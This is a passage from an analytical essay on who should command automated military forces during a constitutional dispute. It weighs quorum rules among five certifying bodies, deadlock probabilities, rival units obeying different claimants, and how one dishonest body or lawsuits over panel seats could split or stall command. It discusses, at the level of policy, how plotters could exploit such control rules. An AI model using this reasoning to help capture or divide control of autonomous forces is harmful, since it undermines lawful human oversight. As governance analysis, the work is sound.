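The best reply is that the quorum decides who commands, and air defences could keep repelling attacks until it does. How the forces behave in the meantime is a separate design choice. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) makes a related point about nuclear war. It describes two avoidable disasters, failing to respond to a real attack and responding to a false alarm. Both become more likely when leaders believe they can only launch immediately or do nothing, so it proposes a third option, "decide under attack".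 A deadlocked panel need not paralyse the forces either, although somebody would still have to decide whether to counterattack or surrender.

Raising each body's availability also makes deadlock rarer without making capture easier. If deputies in other cities and better communications raised it from 0.8 to 0.95, the three-approval rule would deadlock about once in 900 disputes instead of once in 17. Feaver similarly recommends spending on communications and missile defence, because both give leaders more time to consult. The Modern War Institute at West Point published an argument that enforced limits help adoption, since commanders won't confidently use a system whose actions they cannot limit.

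### Rival units and disputed seats

Dividing the automated forces could turn a dispute over command into a war. If the units near the capital obeyed the court and those in the north obeyed the parliament, they might fight each other, with no soldiers present who might hesitate to fire. This has no direct precedent, but Giles David Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

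A country can avoid most of this danger by dividing control of the units while having them all recognize the same arbiter. Ten officers could each command one group, and every group would check the same five signatures before accepting a new president. Suppliers would build their systems separately, but all the systems would follow the same rule.

One dishonest body could still cause a split. If two honest bodies back the president, two back the speaker and the fifth secretly signs for both, each claimant has three approvals. Requiring four would prevent this, because at least three bodies would have to sign for both, but the probability of deadlock would rise to 0.26. Making the bodies publish their rulings in one place, and having the units ignore any body that contradicts itself, would add less deadlock. A unit that has lost its connection couldn't check the rulings, so it should not accept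 a new commander until it can.

Claimants may also dispute who sits on the panel. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone had validly granted that authority. Similarly, a signature can prove that somebody used the electoral commission's key, but not that this person was lawfully the commission's chair.

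If the forces ignored every disputed seat, a plotter could create a deadlock by filing lawsuits over seats. With one body excluded, three of the remaining four would have to approve, and the probability of deadlock would rise from 0.06 to 0.18. With two excluded, all three remaining bodies would have to approve, and it would be 0.49. A better rule would let whoever held the seat on a fixed earlier date keep voting until the other four bodies had settled the dispute. This rule favours existing members, including any whom a plotter has already captured, but captured members would still need help from other bodies.

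This remedy works when one or two seats are in doubt. If rival members claim three of the five seats, the two undisputed bodies can't reach three approvals, so whoever wrote the rule about the earlier date has in effect chosen the commander. By then the country probably has two governments, each with its own court and electoral commission.
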